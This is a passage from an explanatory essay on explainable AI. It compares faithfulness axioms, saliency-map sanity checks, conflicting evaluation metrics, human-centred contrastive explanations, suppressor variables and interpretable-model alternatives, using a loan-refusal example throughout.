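Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms, but so does a version of Shapley's method, and the two can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline has both at 0, and the input has them at 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley's method gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". So the axioms can rule out methods but don't identify a single faithful explanation.

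Whether to require implementation invariance also depends on what one thinks a faithful explanation should match. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many faithfulness tests assume that two models reason the same way if they always give the same outputs. This seems doubtful as a claim about inner workings, since two programs can always return the same sorted list while using different procedures. The assumption is acceptable for finding out which inputs affect a loan decision, but not for studying a network's circuits.

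### Comparing explanations with a known answer

An explanation usually can't be compared with the truth, because nobody knows the true attributions for most real models. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), one of several attempts to supply better tests, most metrics can give only a rough idea of how one method compares with others.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual solution in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Researchers create artificial data, choosing which part of each input determines the right answer. They then train a model on the data and measure how much the explanation overlaps with that part. This assumes that an accurate model uses the intended part, but the model may rely on another clue, or it may use a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps to cancel noise in another feature. A faithful explanation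 would then score poorly.

Testing the method on an interpretable model avoids some of this trouble. The lender's scoring table uses only income, debt and missed payments, so an attribution method that gives any credit to the postcode is wrong. A method that works on a short table may still fail on a deep network, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

### The weight-randomisation test

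A saliency map for a picture of a bird often looks like a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until all the learned weights were gone. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it drastically.

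Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers had random weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed much the same however many layers had random weights. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its maps still looked like the bird, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. When the signs were taken into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape is visible even when the gradients are random. A method can therefore satisfy every axiom above and still produce visually misleading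 maps.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as one would expect for a network trained on the correct labels. If a medical explanation stayed the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, a doctor could not learn from it how the scan relates to the disease.

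The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the data. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, so that one network could learn to name the shape and another the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Since both methods passed this modified test, the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

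I don't think the two results conflict.

In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's edges dominate the map whatever the network has learned. A method's dependence on the network shows only when the photograph contains several objects that the map could highlight. Most photographs that developers use for debugging are closer to the single-bird case, so the original warning still applies to them. Passing either version of the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a first step, not as a final judgment on any method.

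### Forty-one groups of metrics

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, January 2026) reviews automatic metrics for explanations. It covers 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics, more than 400 in all, into 41 groups. Faithfulness was the most common target, with 18 groups measuring it directly and three more partly. Comparison with a known answer had the most publications, 119, and deletion tests had 75. Eight groups had only one publication each.

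Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and in their review Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on when to use each one. Readers therefore learn little from a high faithfulness score unless they know which metric the researchers used and why. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that some methods optimise the same quantity that researchers later use to grade them, so a high score for those methods is not independent evidence. They recommend using several complementary metrics and comparing the scores with those of random explanations, but they did not test the metrics against one another.

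Faithfulness metrics often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the explanation method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others. Two more metrics did not correlate with the rest.

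Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which three metrics each prefer a different explanation. A model with four features gives a score of 20, and each explanation assigns a number to every feature:

| Two highest-ranked features | Error in predicting the effect of removing one feature | Score with only these two kept | Score with these two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
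| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 2 and 3 are the pair that best keeps the score up alone, and features 3 and 4 are the pair whose removal lowers it most. This can happen because the features interact.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a list of important features is ambiguous until someone specifies what it is supposed to mean. It might mean that these features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Faithfulness can be measured under either reading, but each calls for a different metric, so people should choose the metric to suit the use.

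They apply this to refusal notices. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley's method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons will list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

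Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither fault any weight. The purpose of the notice therefore rules out some metrics but doesn't determine which one to use.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

A complete account of a model, such as a list of all its weights, may be as hard to understand as the model itself. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out.

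Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation only approximates the model, so a critic can always find inputs for which the two differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A method might be faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive but not for answering questions. It might also be faithful for only some inputs, and people could then use it for those.

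LIME's explanation of the loan decision is faithful to a degree in this sense, because it comes close to the model's score. But Jacovi and Goldberg left other researchers to work out how much faithfulness is enough, and the shortage of thresholds in the 2026 review suggests this work is far from finished.

The answer can't be a single number for all purposes. In the example with the careless branch manager, an explanation that leaves out the branch is off by only 0.06. That error would be harmless for many applicants, but it puts this applicant on the wrong side of the lender's cut-off and makes a refusal look like an approval.

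## The view that a good explanation is one people can use

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends partly on who wants it and why. Some researchers go much further and see explaining as something one person does for another, as in the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that "someone explains something to someone". On this view, nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who asked for it and what they have to do next.

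Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They checked a reading list that a workshop on explainable AI had collected from people in the field. Of the 17 papers on explanation, 11 cited no behavioural research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research.

### What people expect from an explanation

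In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) set out to supply the missing research, using more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The main lesson is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opens the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it shut, but it doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

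A foil also makes the question easier to answer, because only the differences between the two cases matter. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a software agent that fetches coffee and needs a staff card to enter the kitchen. When asked why it got its own card, the agent lists six reasons, including that a colleague was out of her office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

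People also select which causes to include in an explanation. Miller cites a story about a fatal car crash that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people mention only a few of them when they explain the crash. They tend to pick causes that are unusual or deliberate. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present at every launch, so people cite the faulty seals.

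People choose what to include in an explanation according to who is listening. In one experiment, participants explained a man's assault on someone at a school differently depending on whether the listener already knew about the man or about the fight. Telling the listener too much can do harm. When researchers told people how many hours a student studied each week and added irrelevant details, people made less extreme predictions of his grades, apparently because they assumed that the details mattered. The effect disappeared once people heard that the details had been chosen at random. Similarly, a lender who sends an applicant 200 feature scores might lead her to give less weight to the two she needs.

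Miller's remaining point is that people want causes, not probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. This is a problem for machine learning, because a loan model learns only that people with large debts have defaulted more often. The lender can truthfully tell an applicant that her debt lowered her score, but the model contains no account of why debt would make her default, so an explanation that supplied one would go beyond the model.

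### Answering the loan applicant

When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she could have several foils in mind. She may be comparing the refusal with an approval, herself with another person, or this year with last year. Suppose that a debt of £8,000 would have raised her score to 0.85, and that her sister, who owes £5,000, scored 0.88.

| What she wants to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | You owe £12,000. With the same income and a debt of £8,000, you would have got the loan. |
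| Why did you refuse me when you approved my sister? | You both earn £30,000, but she owes only £5,000. |
| Why did you refuse me when you approved the same form last year? | Last year we required a score of 0.75. We now require 0.85. |

With two facts, SHAP's list for her was income +0.30 and debt +0.20. This list compares her with the average applicant, which is not what she asked about. She could easily conclude that her debt had nothing to do with the refusal. If a developer repeated the calculation with her sister's form as the starting point, debt would get −0.08, the whole difference between the two sisters. But no list of feature scores would answer the question about last year, because the cut-off is not part of the model.

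Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe simplified models such as LIME's as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert can use one to work out what would happen if the debt were smaller. The applicant would have to do the same without knowing how far to trust it. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to Newton's physics, which is fine for most engineering but wrong at very large and very small scales. Physicists know where Newton's physics fails, but a lay person usually doesn't know where a LIME explanation does. The paper favours an exchange in which the lay person can ask further questions and contest the decision. If the £12,000 includes a loan the applicant has already repaid, the short answer about debt shows her what to dispute.

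The best form of explanation depends on the person and the circumstances. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend counterfactuals for applicants and loan officers, and feature attribution for developers and auditors. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart environments, users preferred an explanation of the cause when they were short of time and a counterfactual when they wanted to change the situation.

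The lender still has to work out which question she is asking. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the questioner wondered why he robbed anything at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people avoid this mistake. They gave 200 people 15 short scenarios, such as a woman opening a window. One group chose which alternative the questioner had in mind, and other groups chose what might happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead. Choices of what could have happened instead predicted the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what might happen next. So people seem to work out the questioner's alternative in hindsight, from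 what the event makes them think could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same task, with three options per scenario. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models agreed in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from guessing. Newer models may well do better. A lender could also ask the applicant which question she means.

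### Three levels of evaluation

If the quality of an explanation depends on its user, researchers should presumably test it on users. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of testing in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or something close to it. Loan officers might decide applications with and without explanations while researchers count the officers' mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the explanations with ones written by people, since a colleague's advice might help just as much. These tests give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of time and need busy experts.

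Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simplified task, which is cheaper and allows larger samples. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out how to change the input to get a different output.

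Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after such experiments have validated the measure, although it may also suit methods at an early stage or cases where an experiment would be unethical. Deletion tests and the other automatic faithfulness metrics are evaluations of this kind. By this standard, researchers who report a good deletion score still have to show that better scores go with better results for users.

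### Explanations as a means to a decision

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that the field has never settled what an explanation is supposed to do. Some researchers prove that their explanations match the model, and others ask people whether the explanations seem intuitive. Many never check whether people make better decisions with them. Hullman wants researchers to first name the decision an explanation is meant to support, then judge the explanation by how much it improves that decision.

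In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) turn this view into a calculation. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the unknown fact that success depends on, the information available, and a score for each combination of action and fact. A loan officer can approve or refuse, doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, and might score one point for each correct decision. The applicant instead has to decide whether to put effort into paying off her debt without knowing whether it will get her the loan.

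Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants would repay their loans. An officer who approved everyone without reading the forms would be right 70 times. An ideal decision-maker, who made the best possible use of the forms, would be right 85 times. The difference of 15 is the theoretic value of explanation, and it shows whether judging applicants individually could improve decisions.

Now suppose real officers, who see the forms and the model's score, are already right 80 times. If their mistakes follow no pattern that one could correct without the forms, an explanation's human-complementary value is 5, the most correct decisions it can add. Finally, the researchers give explanations to a random half of the officers. If those officers are right 82 times, the behavioural value is 2 out of a possible 5.

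The ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from the explanation. A method such as LIME computes its explanation from the form and the model, so the explanation can contain no information about the applicant beyond what is in the form. Guo and colleagues conclude that such explanations can help only because people fail to make full use of the information they have. If so, in the many experiments where explanations made little difference, the explanations may have been bad, or people may already have been doing so well that there was little left to gain.

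The calculation assumes that the score captures everything that matters. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a model that rejects a trans person's loan application because trans people have less job security. A loan officer who learned this might approve the loan on principle, and the calculation could count the approval as a mistake. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly.

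### Convincing but false explanations

The main objection to the human-centred view is that people may prefer a simple explanation to a true one. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which a patient's symptoms fitted either one disease or two. People favoured the single disease, and they still did, though less strongly, when Lombrozo gave them figures that made two diseases more likely. An explanation designed to satisfy this preference would sometimes be false.

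Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the goal is to create trust. This is strange advice for a lender whose model makes mistakes. Elsewhere, though, the survey treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and it endorses rules of conversation that forbid saying what you believe to be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem. Explainers sometimes aim to persuade, while the person asking wants to understand the decision. For example, the lender would like the applicant to accept the refusal, but she wants to know whether she should accept it.

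Their main example is a film review. The reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short, and the model wrongly classes the review as negative. The model has two parts: one selects a few words, and the other classes the review from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part sees nothing else. But suppose the first part has already reacted to "Iran", which often appears in negative reviews, and was trained to choose words that people would choose. It then passes on "disappointed", and the user sees an understandable mistake instead of the model's bias against Iran.

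The case is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that the selection of words can carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to predict such models' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one film-review model, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the second part of the model used the positions.

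Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must be faithful and must also work in the way people take it to work. People read purposes into what a machine does, which psychologists call social attribution. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the model first summarised the review and then judged the summary. If it did not, even a faithful highlight will mislead them. They propose that the model first decide from the full text. A second step then selects words, and a check confirms that those words alone produce the same decision. Users can then correctly read the highlight as evidence for a decision already made. However, the check would not guarantee that the highlight includes "Iran", because "disappointed" alone might produce a negative result.

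### Testing performance instead of satisfaction

Defenders of the human-centred view can reply that the objection applies only when people judge explanations by how satisfying they are. A false explanation often fails when people have to use it. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode, participants in a counterfactual simulation who believed it relied on her debt would wrongly predict that a smaller debt would get her the loan.

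Better decisions are weaker evidence that an explanation is true than better predictions of the model's output. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. The random heatmaps contained no information about the model, so they could not have helped anyone predict its output. To detect a false explanation, researchers have to choose a task that people will fail if they believe the explanation.

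## The view that an explanation must correctly answer a stated question

Designing such a task requires knowing what the explanation claims, which is often unclear for a list of feature scores. When the loan applicant reads that her income has a score of 0.33, she might take it to mean that the model uses her income, that people with her income tend to repay, or that a higher income would get her the loan. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

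Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the inventors of most explanation methods never choose between such claims, but publish an algorithm and let "importance" mean whatever it computes. In the loan example, LIME gave income 0.33 and SHAP gave it 0.30. Neither number is a mistake, because Ribeiro and colleagues did not define which features LIME should highlight, so there is no correct answer to compare its score with. Haufe and colleagues argue that the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't solve this problem, because they are sanity checks and don't define a correct score.

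They want researchers to work in the opposite order. A researcher would first find out what somebody needs to know, then turn it into a formal problem, and then design a method. A mathematical analysis and tests on artificial data with known answers would follow. Improvements in secondary qualities, such as stability, would come last.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues offer the statistical association property (SAP) as an example of a formal requirement. A feature attribution method has this property if it gives a clearly nonzero score only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The target is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, not the model's output. A feature is associated with the target if knowing that feature alone changes the odds of the outcome. The SAP is meant as a minimum, so a method could have it and still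 be wrong in other ways.

A good model does not automatically satisfy this, because a feature unrelated to the outcome can still help predict it. Martin and Haufe (2026) give an example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Healthy people who have not eaten average 85, each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and diabetes adds 40. A reading of 125 is therefore typical of both a diabetic patient who ate nothing and a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. What a patient ate that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but a good model needs that information to distinguish the two cases.

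Breakfast is a suppressor variable here, useful only for removing noise from the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe calculate a negative Shapley value for a large breakfast, as if eating carbohydrates made diabetes less likely.

### A model that needs a useless feature

Haufe and colleagues' main example is simple enough to solve exactly. Patients belong to one of two equally common classes, Z = +1 or Z = −1, and the model sees two measurements:

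X1 = Z + H1

X2 = H2

H1 and H2 are random noise with an average of zero. Suppose their variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8. X2 is pure noise, so guesses of the class from X2 alone would be right half the time. But X2 can be used to estimate much of the noise in X1.

With X1 alone, the best rule is to guess +1 whenever X1 is positive, which is right about 87% of the time. With both measurements, one can estimate the noise in X1 as roughly 1.01 times X2 and subtract it. This removes 64% of the noise variance and raises the accuracy to about 97%. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the best model is

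f = 0.70 X1 − 0.71 X2

and it guesses +1 when f is positive.

Take a patient in class +1 whose noise values are H1 = −1.2 and H2 = −0.9. Then X1 is −0.2, and the rule that uses X1 alone puts the patient in the wrong class. The two-feature model gives −0.14 + 0.64 = 0.50 and gets the class right. Several explanation methods give these numbers for the patient:

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
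| SHAP, filling in a missing feature from all patients | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| SHAP, filling it in from similar patients | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual (smallest change that flips the output) | −0.35 | +0.36 |

Every row gives X2 a substantial number, and in the two SHAP rows X2 gets most of the credit for the correct answer.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived general formulas for this problem. Five methods not in the table also give X2 a nonzero score: LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through a network layer by layer), partial dependence plots (which show the average output as one feature varies) and permutation importance (which measures how much worse the model does when one feature's values are shuffled).

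Deletion tests do not detect the problem. Removing X2 lowers the model's accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that lists X2 as important would pass a deletion test. Using a simpler model does not help either, since this one has only two weights, and someone who read them directly would get the numbers in the first row.

A few methods do give X2 a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the model's output across the data. Wilming and colleagues attribute these methods' success to their use of correlations in the training data, which are not used by methods based only on the model.

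### How an expert could reject the better model

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a doctor judges the two models above this way. The doctor knows that X2 has nothing to do with the disease, sees it marked as at least as important as X1, and concludes that the model has learned nonsense. The other model's explanation looks sensible because it includes only X1. The doctor would therefore choose the model that is wrong 13% of the time over the one that is wrong 3% of the time.

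Suppressors are probably common in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees sex marked as important may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, if an auditor finds a nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model, the model could be favouring men, or it could be correcting for a test on which men and women have different baselines.

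A recent experiment with photographs also suggests that experts could reject good models, though for a different reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of each species had one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, networks trained on the first set scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with the species. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 on every test. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for both kinds of network, and even for networks trained without any watermarks. A developer who rejected every network with a highlighted watermark would therefore also reject the reliable ones.

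Clark and colleagues found that what a network had learned about the watermark explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted it. They attributed most of the effect to the watermark's sharp, conspicuous edges. So suppression may be only a small part of the problem for images.

### Why both sides can be right

Defenders of the criticised methods can reply that the model does use X2. If a clerk mistyped X2, the output could change. If developers dropped X2 to save money on measuring it, the model would lose ten percentage points of accuracy. An explanation that gave X2 a score of zero would hide these facts.

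Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the world. They compared the two versions of Shapley values in the table on two problems. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on real loans. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with average values, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell far more with the version that fills in missing features from everyone's data, because it credits only features that the model uses, and a refused applicant wants to know which those are.

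The second problem used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that fills in missing features from similar cases found more of the 40, because it spreads credit among correlated genes, including ones the model left out. A biologist would prefer this version, since the model is only a means of finding the genes. But it doesn't satisfy the SAP either, because it gave X2 a score of 0.33.

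Haufe and colleagues reply that it isn't clear what "using a feature" means. In an even simpler example, Y is the target and X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. If something in the world raises X2, X1 falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits the recorded value of X2 without changing X1. So one can say that the model uses X2, or that it uses X2 to make its output independent of X2.

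The disagreement mostly disappears once the question is explicit. In the example with two classes of patients:

| Question | Answer for X2 |
|---|---|
| Does editing only the recorded value change the output? | Yes |
| Would the model be less accurate without it? | Yes |
| Does it help to predict the class by itself? | No |
| Would changing it in the patient change the patient's class? | No |

Methods such as SHAP address the first question, and the SAP is about the third. The fourth is causal, and Sarpong and Commey warn that attribution scores can answer causal questions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Counterfactuals can also be mistaken for causal answers. The loan applicant needs only a change that flips the output, because the output decides whether she gets the money, but a patient who changes a measurement until the model predicts good health may be just as ill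 as before.

Haufe and colleagues therefore have good reason to object to using these scores for scientific discovery or for choosing treatments. But their claim that the SAP is also necessary for diagnosing models seems too strong. They themselves mention a developer who wants to list the features a model uses so they can remove the rest, and this developer needs to know about X2.

The SAP also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Either feature alone is useless for predicting the target, but together they determine it. A method with the SAP would have to give both a score of zero. Martin and Haufe accept that judging features one at a time misses such interactions. They propose a version of Shapley values that accounts for what causes what. In the diabetes example, it gives breakfast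 a score of zero and counts the information about breakfast towards the glucose reading. However, someone has to supply or estimate a causal diagram. The method becomes impractical with many features, and it does not suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on suppressors. LIME and SHAP reduce a complicated model to a few numbers, much as a statistic such as an average reduces a large dataset to one number. These numbers explain something only if they have an interpretation, which means a clear connection to a question that people have.

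It is clear which question counterfactual explanations answer. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but the methods often disagree, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the history of computability. In the 1930s, several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a problem to be computable, and their very different definitions turned out to be equivalent. This was good evidence that the definitions had captured the idea.

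One could also justify a definition by proving that it is the only one with certain properties, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP, but this convinces only people who agree that those properties are the right ones.

Even statistics with a clear interpretation are easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there is no real effect, yet scientists often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Bordt and colleagues expect scores that never had a clear meaning to be misread even more. They mention people who take a zero score for race as proof that a model is fair. They advise using a fairness measure instead, since researchers have already developed several. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust.

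They therefore disagree with the human-centred view. They think these methods only superficially resemble human explanations, and they expect most of the methods to be useful mainly to experts, as other advanced statistics are. They make an exception for counterfactuals, which a loan applicant can understand without training. They do agree with human-centred researchers that a method should start from a question people care about.

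### Foundations before new methods

In their 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that inventing more explanation methods may not help if the field lacks agreed questions. They want machine-learning researchers to give priority to defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, testing it on the task it is supposed to support, and connecting it to something people can do. They do not ask for a halt to new methods, and their criticism is not mainly aimed at research that studies the inner workings of networks for scientific understanding.

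To see what researchers were working on, they reviewed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper:

| What the paper claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete practical benefit, shown in experiments | 76% |
| Tests of faithfulness | 56% |
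| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

These figures count what the papers claimed, and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not use the language model to judge whether the claims were true. They answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%. An error of that size would hardly affect the contrast between 77% and 11%, but it makes the smaller percentages rough estimates.

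The choice of conferences also affects the results, because the review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of one computer-vision and one language-processing conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 19% of the papers at each, and formal definitions were even rarer. About half of the papers in the main review claimed to study models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. A readable model may not need a faithfulness test, so the 56% may understate how often researchers test post-hoc methods.

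The 76% is harder to reconcile with the paper's complaint that explanations rarely affect real work. The question counted any experiment that showed a benefit, such as finding a spurious signal in a standard dataset, which is very different from use in a hospital or bank. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account, Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's lead authors, recalls that a workshop they held in 2023 to showcase practical uses attracted surprisingly few papers about applications. The organisers wondered whether the successes were hidden inside companies, so they also surveyed practitioners.

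Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so researchers should drop them and try others. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and could be goals and tests for future ones. Another is that new methods bring useful results sooner. They accept that this can happen, but think clear principles would save more effort in the long run by helping researchers avoid dead ends.

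The third objection is that theory often comes after working methods. Deep learning worked well before anyone understood why, and explanation methods might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could see their progress because error rates on shared benchmarks kept falling. XAI researchers have no comparable measure, so they might produce many new methods without making progress.

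This is a good reply, but it supports better tests more than formal definitions. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that guided much of the progress in computer vision, gave researchers a task on which a method could clearly fail, without defining seeing. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent in XAI and admits that the group's papers don't always meet the checklist they recommend. He is reluctant to waive only one item, that a paper's claims should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove them wrong.

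## The view that models should be transparent or tested instead of explained afterwards

Moshkovitz and colleagues want better foundations for explanation methods, but they prefer interpretable models wherever these are feasible. One of these colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, has argued since 2018 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would allow black boxes that perform well, but would rely on expert testing instead of explanations for users.

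### Why an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model built to reproduce the black box's outputs. If it matched the black box perfectly, a lender could use it to make decisions and discard the black box. So as long as the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of applications, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

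A second model built to explain the first can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, after allowing for age and criminal history. But ProPublica's model was linear, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a linear model, which cannot represent nonlinear effects of age, can attribute them to race instead. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race at all.

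Some explanations are too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Each shows which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them.

Developers who explain a black box also have two models to check when something looks odd. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that chose scanning protocols for neuroradiology patients. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted made the model perform much worse, so the explanations passed a deletion test. Yet experts found that the method often highlighted generic words and missed the clinically decisive ones. The model may have relied on the wrong words, or the explanations may have misdescribed it.

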